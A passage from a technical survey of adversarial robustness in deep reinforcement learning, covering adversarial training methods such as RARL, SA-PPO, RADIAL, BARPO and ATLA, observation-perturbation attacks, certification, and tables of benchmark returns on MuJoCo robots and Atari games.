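| DDPG with random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
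| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA was best in none of the columns. It did much better on InvertedDoublePendulum, a harder task with two linked poles, where a fall ends the run and adds a penalty:

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
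| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's agents fell in 8% of runs, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods, excluding training with random forces. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of the nine combinations of masses. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic version of Tessler and colleagues' method. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA's cost was not distinguishable from that of training with random forces. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would do most damage, but two pendulum tasks are too few to confirm this.

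The same experiments offer an independent, though narrow, check on RARL. On the single pendulum, it performed almost the same as plain DDPG, except with the worst combination of masses, where it did worse. On the double pendulum, RARL was the best of the older methods under strong forces, but random pushes gave better results under weak forces and for eight of the nine mass combinations. These results support Pinto and colleagues' argument for a learned adversary over a random one only for strong forces. The experiments do not replicate the original ones, which used TRPO and in which the gains were largest on legged robots.

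## A theory of perturbed observations and the agents built on it

RARL's adversary does not change what the agent observes, so the theory behind RARL does not cover false observations. In a Markov game both players see the true state, and in a robust Markov decision process the uncertainty is about the effects of actions. Partially observable Markov decision processes allow misleading observations, but they assume that each one occurs with a fixed probability, whereas an attacker picks the worst one. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that adversarially trained agents did badly in their tests, therefore defined a new model and derived a different kind of training from it.

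### The attacker's own decision problem

A state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, is an ordinary decision process plus a perturbation set B(s) for every state s. Each step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent chooses an action using its policy for that observation, π(·|ν(s)).
4. The environment responds to the action from the true state s and pays the true reward.

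The attacker ν is a fixed function, so it always reports the same state in the same way, as do FGSM and similar attacks on a frozen network. This restriction does not weaken the attacker against a fixed policy, because the attacker then faces an ordinary decision problem in which its actions are the false observations and its rewards are the negative of the agent's. Such problems always have a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

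The value of a policy under its worst attacker therefore satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that follow:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here p is the probability of each next state and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy, because everything else depends on the true state. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time.

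For the cleaning robot with the misreported gauge, we start with a guess of 0 for the value of both states. After one pass, half charge is worth −10 and full charge is still worth 0. After the second pass, full charge is worth −8, its known value under attack, and further passes change neither value.

### Three states and no best policy

Evaluating a fixed policy is easy, then. Choosing the best one is harder, and Zhang and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent in one of three states can stay or move on:

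| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on | Next state after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can report any state as any other. Without an attacker, the agent should move on from state 1 and stay in the other two. It then earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker can ruin this policy by reporting state 1 as state 2 and the other two as state 1, because the agent then takes the unrewarded action every time.

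A policy that ignores its observations gives the attacker nothing to work with. The table compares several of these with the ordinary optimum:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
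| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies stay on some observations and move on others, so the attacker can reduce their value to 0. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither does as well as a coin toss in every state. This proves that the best deterministic policy in an SA-MDP can be worse than a random one, which never happens in an ordinary decision process.

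The example also has no policy that is best in every state. The best possible value in states 2 and 3 is 100, and an agent can reach it only by always staying there. It must then stay on every observation, including "state 1", because otherwise the attacker would show it "state 1". But an agent that always stays earns nothing in state 1, where tossing a coin would earn 50. The last two rows, which come from solving the same equations for other probabilities, show the same tradeoff in smaller steps. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 19 points in state 2 and loses 18 in state 1.

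The theorem rules out only a single memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. If the designer knows how likely the agent is to start in each state, the designer can rank the policies by their average value, and a best one exists when there are finitely many states and actions. For example, an agent that always starts in state 2 should stay.

### From lost value to a penalty

Since there may be no policy that is best in every state, Zhang and colleagues looked instead for a way to limit how much reward an attack can take away. The coin-tossing agent loses none because its behaviour doesn't depend on the observation. An agent whose behaviour changes only slightly as the observation varies within the perturbation set should lose only a little.

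To make this exact, let D be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s). For a finite set of actions, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose two copies of the agent, one attacked and one not, start in the same state. Their random draws can be matched so that, at each step before they first differ, they choose different actions with probability at most D. Until then, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. Afterward, their returns, discounted from the step where they first differ, can differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward. The discounted probabilities of a first difference at each step sum to at most D/(1 − γ), so the attack lowers the expected return by at most 2RD/(1 − γ)².

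Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the same bound by another route, from an earlier theorem about how far the values of two policies can differ:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R\,D$$

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the coefficient of D is 19,802. Values in the three-state example never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. D is far larger for trained agents. The theorem gives a reason to reduce D, but its bound is too loose to predict how well an agent will perform when its observations are perturbed.

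Small changes in behaviour guarantee a small loss, but large changes may also be harmless, for instance when two actions are equally good. An agent can also make D zero by ignoring its observations, so training has to balance the penalty against the ordinary objective.

### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Total variation distance is awkward to compute for the bell-curve policies that PPO uses on robots. It is never more than the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, however, and that has a simple formula when the two curves have the same width. SA-PPO adds this penalty to PPO's loss, multiplied by a weight κ:

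$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Here μ(s) is the average action in state s and Σ is the covariance matrix. For a single joint whose action has a standard deviation of 0.5, a false observation that shifts the average by 0.1 gives a penalty of ½ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.02. The penalty has the same form as the consistency term in TRADES. The MAD attack is designed to increase this same quantity, so it is a weaker test of SA-PPO than of other agents.

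DDPG always takes the same action in a given state, so any change in that action would give a total variation distance of 1. SA-DDPG assumes a little noise around each action, which makes the total variation distance roughly proportional to the distance between the actions. It then penalises how far apart the actions are.

For DQN, the only thing that matters is whether the top action changes. If a* is the best action for the true observation, SA-DQN's penalty is

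$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

Suppose a Pong agent prefers moving up in a given frame, but in the worst altered version of that frame it values moving up at 1.2 and staying still at 1.5. The penalty is the difference, 0.3. Once moving up leads by more than the small margin c in every altered version, the penalty stops falling and no longer affects training on that frame.

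Zhang and colleagues let the agent act on true observations during training and introduced the perturbations gradually. SA-PPO's perturbation budget rises from zero over the first three quarters of training, and SA-DQN trains for 1.5 million frames before the penalty begins.

### Searching for the worst observation and bounding it

Each penalty contains a maximum over false observations. Zhang and colleagues approximated it in two ways.

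One way is to search for the worst observation, using PGD for DQN and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for the robots. Langevin dynamics is the noisy gradient search used in the MAD attack. Ten steps were enough for PPO. A search can miss the worst observation, so the penalty it computes may be too low.

The other is to compute an upper limit that holds for every false observation. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes z = 2x − 1, passes z and −z through separate ReLU units, and adds the results. The output is the absolute value of z, so it never exceeds 0.2. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. It finds that z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, that each ReLU outputs at most 0.2, and that the sum is at most 0.4. This limit is valid but twice the true maximum, because the two units can't both reach 0.2 for the same input.

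Convex relaxation gives a tighter limit because it tracks how each unit depends on z. Over this range, the line 0.5z + 0.1 lies on or above one ReLU's output, and the line −0.5z + 0.1 lies on or above the other's. When we add the lines, the z terms cancel and leave 0.2, the exact answer. In large networks the limits are rarely exact, but they are still valid, so training can keep the penalty small by pushing down its limit. Zhang and colleagues combined interval arithmetic with these lines to save time. An Atari agent still took about 50 hours to train this way, compared with 40 hours using the search and 15 for ordinary DQN.

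### Returns of the regularised agents

These are the results for PPO, where "attacked" means the lowest average return under any of the five attacks:

| Robot | PPO, natural | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO (search), natural | SA-PPO (search), attacked | SA-PPO (relaxation), natural | SA-PPO (relaxation), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
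| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

On Humanoid, SA-PPO even earned more under attack than PPO did without one. Zhang and colleagues had strengthened the PPO baseline by retuning it, which raised its reward on Humanoid from about 2,000 under the published settings to about 5,000. They also trained each kind of agent at least 15 times, and SA-PPO's advantage persisted. They suggest that the penalty helps with learning itself when observations have many coordinates, as Humanoid's 376 do.

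The Hopper agent was much less robust, losing 60% of its return. The measured loss depends heavily on the attack. The same agent kept a return of 3,643 under a version of the Robust Sarsa attack that lacked the smoothness term in its critic, so a researcher using that version would have concluded that the agent was immune.

SA-DDPG raised the return under attack on all five tasks. On Ant, for example, the return rose from 142 to about 2,000. On InvertedPendulum, the agent trained with search reached a return of only 423, while the one trained with relaxation kept the full 1,000. For PPO, search gave the better result on all three robots, so neither solver is better in general.

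On the Atari games, with a budget of 1/255, SA-DQN did as follows under 10-step PGD:

| Game | Search, natural | Search, attacked | Relaxation, natural | Relaxation, attacked | Relaxation, certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

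The Pong agent trained with ordinary adversarial training scored −21 under the same attack. Extending PGD to 50 steps barely changed the returns of the relaxation-trained agents.

### What a certified action guarantees

The last column is the share of actions certified for this budget. An action a* is certified if the upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) is at or below zero for every other action a. Search-trained agents had no certified actions in any game, even in Pong, where PGD did not harm their performance.

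If every action in a run has a certificate, the attacker cannot change any of them, so the return is also guaranteed, though only for that run. A single uncertified step removes this guarantee, because the attacker may then steer the game into situations that the original run never reached. Finding the worst return would require trying every action that might follow. With two possible actions at each of 30 uncertified steps, that means about a billion runs, and in Road Runner more than half of all steps were uncertified.

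Robots are even harder to certify. Their actions vary continuously, so perturbing an observation will almost inevitably change the action, and a certificate can only limit the size of that change. Turning this limit into a bound on lost reward would require bounds on how the whole simulated body responds.

### RADIAL and the cost of a wrong action

SA-DQN penalises a change of action even when the new action is just as good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, corrected this with a method called RADIAL. It uses interval arithmetic to find the highest and lowest value that each action could have within the perturbation set. It then penalises overlaps between these ranges, weighted by how much worse the other action is:

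$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y d_y\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\big)\Big],\qquad d_y=\max\big(0,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

Here a is the action taken, y runs over the alternatives, and the lines above and below Q mark its upper and lower bounds. Suppose moving up is worth 2 and could fall to 1.4 under attack, while staying still is worth 1 and could rise to 1.5. Then d is 1, the overlap including the margin is 1.5 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the penalty is 0.6. If staying still were also worth 2, the penalty would be zero however much the ranges overlapped.

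For PPO, RADIAL instead computes the loss with pessimistic probabilities. It uses the lowest possible probability for actions that turned out better than expected and the highest for those that turned out worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained the Atari agents with a budget of 1/255 and also tested them at larger budgets. In Pong, SA-DQN and RADIAL both scored 21 at 3/255, but at 5/255 SA-DQN fell to −19.8 while RADIAL stayed at 21. In Road Runner at 5/255, RADIAL scored 23,820 and SA-DQN scored 3,350. RADIAL's total training time was 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

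They also proposed the *Greedy Worst-Case Reward*, which takes less computation than checking every possible run because it needs only one. At each step it uses the limits to list the actions that an attack might cause, takes the one the agent values least, and continues from there. This is a rule of thumb, since the action with the lowest value now may not lead to the lowest return, but it usually matched the exhaustive calculation in a small Freeway test where that calculation was feasible.

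By this measure, SA-DQN's return in Road Runner was zero, although its return under PGD was 44,300. The limits may be too loose, so that the calculation includes actions no attack could cause, or PGD may fail to find damaging attacks. An A3C agent with no robust training kept a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD at 3/255, and some agents scored slightly higher when attacked, which suggests that PGD is somewhat weak. PGD only searches for a change in the agent's action, and occasionally the new action is better.

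RADIAL also made agents more robust on levels they had not trained on. In Fruitbot, a game that generates its levels at random, perturbations of size 5/255 lowered ordinary PPO's score on unseen levels from 26.1 to 8.5, but lowered RADIAL-PPO's only from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, another such game, RADIAL reduced the score on the training levels without perturbations from 8.7 to 6.6.

### Attacks that leave the best action unchanged

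All these methods treat robustness and natural return as goals to balance, partly because of the theorem that there may be no policy that is best in every state. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which extends a 2024 conference paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the two goals do not conflict in most tasks. An altered Pong frame usually still shows where the ball is, so the best response to the altered frame is also the best response to the true one.

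They build this into the model. Let Q* be the action values under the best ordinary policy. In the *intrinsic* SA-MDP, the attacker may use only false observations that have the same best action as the truth:

$$B^*(s)=\Big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\Big\}$$

An optimal robust policy then exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. An agent that follows Q* takes the same action whichever allowed observation it sees, so attacks don't reduce its return. No other policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can always report the true state, and no policy beats the ordinary optimum when observations are true.

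In the three-state example, the definition removes the difficulty by forbidding the attack that caused it. The best action is to move on in state 1 and to stay in states 2 and 3. The attacker may therefore confuse state 2 with state 3, but not either of them with state 1, and the ordinary optimum is worth 100 again. Likewise, the attacker may no longer misreport the cleaning robot's gauge. The non-existence theorem still holds for the attacks it covers.

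Li and colleagues know this, and their main argument is that such attacks are rare. They prove that in a continuous state space, the excluded cases all lie within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps. They estimate that these cases would occupy a tiny volume, roughly ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

That estimate looks too optimistic. Where Q* is continuous, regions with different best actions have to meet along a surface of ties, not just at the isolated points for which the estimate would hold. The layer within ε of a surface has a volume proportional to ε, and in high dimensions even a thin layer can fill most of the space. Suppose the best action depended on whether an image's average brightness was above one half, and the image had 28,224 independent, evenly distributed pixel values. Shifting every pixel by 1/255 could then move about 98% of images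 across the boundary. No real game works like this, but the example shows that a small budget alone doesn't make the excluded cases rare. How often an agent visits them also matters, and a car spends much of its time near decisions about when to brake.

A better defence of their position is that confusing two nearly tied actions does little harm. If Q* changes by at most Lε within the perturbation set, the best action for the false observation is at most 2Lε worse than the best action for the true one. Over a whole run, the loss is at most 2Lε/(1 − γ). In smooth problems, the ordinary optimum is therefore nearly robust even against attacks that the intrinsic model excludes. The argument fails where Q* jumps. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their own model with a car near a wall, where a small error in its measured position can make it crash instead of turning safely.

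Li and colleagues therefore set the non-existence theorem aside by assumption instead of addressing it, though this may do little harm for smooth tasks and small budgets.

### Beliefs about the true state

When the observation hides what the agent needs to know, the agent can still use its memory, as the cleaning robot can by alternating between its two actions. Memory helps even if the outcome of an action is uncertain. If the charger fails one time in five, the robot should believe that its battery is full with probability 0.8 after one attempt at recharging, 0.96 after two and 0.992 after three. Cleaning after one attempt is too risky, because the penalty for running flat is 10. The best plan is to recharge three times before each cleaning, which gives a full battery a value of about 2.7, compared with 0 for recharging for ever.

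Belief-based defences keep a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the possible true states, and choose an action that is safe across those states. Li and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Sun and Zheng (2024) that combines a pessimistic policy with belief estimates and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up altered observations. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) train agents to reduce an "adversarial counterfactual error", which they define over beliefs about the true state. These methods require the agent to have a reasonable model of how its environment changes, and an attacker who knows that model can try to distort the belief too.

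### Small average errors and large local ones

Ordinary agents are trained to approach the ordinary optimum, so if that optimum is robust, it is puzzling that they are so fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average *Bellman error* over the situations it meets. This error is the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in some situations.

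Suppose the states form a line from 0 to 1, and action A is worth 1 more than action B everywhere. A network estimates both values correctly except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide, where it overrates B by 2. Its average error is 0.0002, and without an attacker it chooses wrongly in one state out of 10,000. But every state lies within 0.005 of one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by that much can always make the network choose B. This vulnerability is apparent from the largest error, which is 2, but not from the average. If both estimated values were within 0.5 of the truth everywhere, no attack could reverse their order.

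Li and colleagues prove more generally that, in some problems, a network can be arbitrarily close to Q* by any ordinary average and still have a damaging false observation near almost every state. Making the largest error small prevents this. They also prove that a small maximum Bellman error guarantees a small maximum error in Q, which is useful because Bellman errors can be computed without knowing Q*, which is unknown in practice.

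Their method for DQN, called CAR-DQN, aims to reduce this maximum, but it has to use a substitute because no finite sample can reveal the largest error over a continuous space. In four Atari games, with five training runs each, its returns were almost identical with and without a 10-step PGD attack. This supports their claim when the changes to game frames are small, which is where the assumption about best actions is most plausible.

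### Why worst-case training gets stuck

Robots proved more difficult. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, trained PPO agents directly for the highest return under a worst-case attacker. In the intrinsic model, this objective has the same best policy as ordinary training, but in practice it lowered natural return by between 32% and 72%.

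Their explanation is that an attacker hardly affects the score of a robust policy but greatly lowers the score of a fragile one. If every path from a poor robust policy to a good one leads through fragile ones, gradient steps would first have to lower the score, so training stops at the poor policy. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

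Their remedy, BARPO, gives the attacker a less destructive goal, which is to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, as MAD does, regardless of reward. The agent learns to earn a high return while acting on the attacker's false observations, and the training loss also includes the ordinary objective for true observations.

Li and colleagues compared the PPO version, BAR-PPO, with earlier methods under six attacks, two of which use attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They trained 17 agents per method and report the median one. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack:

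| Robot | PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

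The older methods' results differ under these stronger attacks. SA-PPO's Walker2d agent kept a return of 2,468 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests but only 997 here. RADIAL-PPO beat SA-PPO on Walker2d and Hopper when Oikarinen and colleagues tested both methods with MAD alone, but it did worse than SA-PPO in both environments here. Differences in training may explain some of this, since RADIAL-PPO's natural return on Walker2d was also less than half the 5,252 that Oikarinen and colleagues reported.

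BAR-PPO had the highest worst-case return on every robot. To find out why, Li and colleagues added the ordinary objective to worst-case training without changing its attacker. On Ant, this raised natural return back to 5,390, but return under attack was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BAR-PPO. HalfCheetah showed the same pattern. The ordinary objective seems to restore natural performance, while BAR-PPO's gentler attacker seems to provide much of the robustness.

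Even so, BAR-PPO lost between 34% and 64% of its return under the most damaging attack, whereas the best policy in the intrinsic model would lose nothing. These experiments do not show whether training still fails to find that policy or whether, at these budgets, some false readings change which action is best, in which case no such policy exists.

### Guarantees for a whole run

Tests like these can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate for the return itself would be more useful, and randomised smoothing is one way to get it. Li and colleagues note that Kumar and colleagues, among others, applied this method to agents in 2022. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting. An attack then only shifts the centre of the noise, and a small shift cannot make a likely outcome very unlikely.

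Suppose the noisy agent's return exceeds some threshold with probability p when nobody attacks it. If the attacker's changes over the whole run have a total length of at most B, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, the return still exceeds the threshold with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and B equal to σ, the guarantee is about 91%, and it needs no knowledge of how the environment works.

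However, B covers the entire run. Hopper has 11 coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues' attackers could change each by 0.075 at every one of up to 1,000 steps, which gives a B of about 7.9. To obtain the 91% guarantee against such an attacker, the agent would have to hop while adding noise to each reading roughly 100 times as large as the attack on it.

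## Agents trained against a learned adversary

The attacks described so far, from FGSM to Robust Sarsa, choose each false observation separately. Some use a critic to look ahead, but the critic estimates the agent's future reward if there are no further attacks. An attacker that plans a whole sequence of perturbations can do more damage, and reinforcement learning can train such an attacker.

### Two bridges

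*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) describes an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. Suppose the narrow bridge gives a return of 10, the wide bridge gives 8, and falling off the narrow one gives −10. An attacker who falsifies the agent's observations can make it choose the other bridge at the fork or take a wrong step on the narrow one.

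At the fork, the agent's best action is to take the narrow bridge. Huang and colleagues' attack pushes it away from that action, so it takes the wide bridge and still earns 8. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack has the same result, because the wide bridge has the lower value of the two. An attacker who plans ahead leaves the agent alone at the fork, waits until it is on the narrow bridge, and then makes it fall.

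Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, called the first kind of attacker myopic. They examined four common objectives for single-step attacks, including MAD's, and proved that each can miss the worst attack in some decision problem, even when the attacker optimises it perfectly.

### The attacker's own learning problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a planning attacker from a lemma in their 2020 paper on SA-MDPs, the one that turns an attack on a fixed policy π into an ordinary decision problem. After a false observation ŝ, the next state s′ follows with probability

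$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. Several actions may lead to the same next state with different rewards, so the attacker's expected reward is a weighted average:

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}$$

A false observation outside the perturbation set earns a large penalty instead. The best policy for this problem is the attacker that does π the most harm. In the bridge example, the attacker can earn 10 on the narrow bridge by making the agent fall. At the fork, its expected return is therefore 10 if it does nothing and −8 if it diverts the agent.

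Any reinforcement learning algorithm can now solve the inner problem, and Zhang and colleagues used PPO. Their attacker's network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to it. The program clips that change to the budget, then passes the altered state to the agent. The attacker must be able to run the agent many times, but it doesn't need the agent's gradients or parameters.

They compared this attacker with five older attacks, including Robust Sarsa and MAD. These are the returns of PPO agents and of agents trained with the SA-PPO penalty:

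| Robot | PPO, strongest older attack | PPO, learned attacker | SA-PPO, natural | SA-PPO, strongest older attack | SA-PPO, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 268 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The older attacks had mostly stopped the PPO-trained Ant and HalfCheetah from moving. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which gives a negative return. SA-PPO agents lost between 17% (HalfCheetah) and 71% (Hopper) of their natural return.

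Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this attacker because a neural network only approximates the best policy. Their caution is justified, because their 2020 paper reported a return under attack of 2,076 for an SA-PPO Walker2d agent with the same natural return of 4,487, well below the 2,908 under this attacker.

Finding a strong attacker also takes many attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings for each agent and reported the most damaging one. Sun and colleagues later tried 216 settings on Walker2d. Only one produced an attacker that cut the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A researcher who trained only a few attackers could easily have concluded that this undefended agent was robust.

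### A gridworld without a neural network

An agent can be fragile either because its network reacts sharply to tiny changes in the input, as image classifiers do, or because its policy leaves no room for error even when the network processes every input correctly. Zhang and colleagues isolated the second weakness with an agent that has no network.

The agent moves through a grid of cells. It earns 1 for reaching a target, which ends the run, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. It stores the value of every cell in a table and computes the best policy exactly, with a discount factor of 0.9. With true observations, it reaches the target easily. The attacker may report any cell as one of its four neighbours. It solves its own decision problem and then makes the agent repeatedly enter a trap without reaching the target. The agent's total reward falls without limit, although its discounted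 return cannot fall below −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

No amount of smoothing the network could fix this agent. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, using the example of an agent that can take two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A small steering error would be fatal on that route but harmless on the other, so the SA-PPO penalty can keep errors small and still leave the agent on the dangerous route.

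Zhang and colleagues then held the attacker fixed and looked for the agent's best policy. Each true state now produces false observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. The best policy generally depends on past observations and actions. For example, an agent that has just moved right from a known cell can rule out some of the cells that could have produced the next observation.

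In the gridworld, SARSOP, a program that solves small problems of this kind, found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost cancelled the attack. However, this policy was computed against one frozen attacker, and a new attacker trained against it might find another weakness.

### Alternating training with memory

SARSOP cannot handle problems as large as controlling a simulated robot, so Zhang and colleagues adapted RARL's training loop to attacks that falsify the agent's observations. In their method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), the agent and the attacker alternate, each receiving one PPO update per round.

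In RARL, both players observe the true state, whereas ATLA's agent sees only the attacker's altered version of it, which makes its task harder. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the true state to train the agent's policy and value estimates, but the results were worse.

To give the agent a memory, they used an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next. Some versions also include a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack:

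| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Pattanaik and colleagues' method | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
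| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Adding memory barely helped ordinary PPO, but it raised ATLA's return under attack on every robot. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their results SA-PPO scores higher on both.

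The results for Ant support the distinction between the two weaknesses. Ant's observations have 111 coordinates, compared with 11 for Hopper, which gives an attacker many more ways to mislead the network. ATLA with memory kept a return of only 716 on Ant, and adding the penalty raised it to 3,765. On Hopper, by contrast, SA-PPO did not match the best ATLA agent at any penalty strength, and the strongest penalty lowered its natural return to 1,436.

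ATLA trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for PPO. Alternating updates can keep two players adapting to each other without settling, as happened with the bracing robot and its adversary, but Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably in all four environments. Returns still sometimes fell during training. Under Robust Sarsa, Hopper's return dropped from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end, and Walker2d's dropped from 1,744 to 739 between the 40% and 60% marks before recovering.

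### A director and an actor

ATLA's attacker has to output a complete false observation. For an Atari agent that sees four frames, this means choosing 28,224 numbers at every step, although the agent has at most 18 actions to choose from. Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts, in a method called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). The *director* is trained by reinforcement learning and picks the action that the agent should be made to take. The *actor*, which has nothing to do with DDPG's actor, is a gradient attack that looks for a perturbation to cause it:

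$$g(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

On the way to the valley, the director would learn to ask for the narrow bridge and then for a step to the side.

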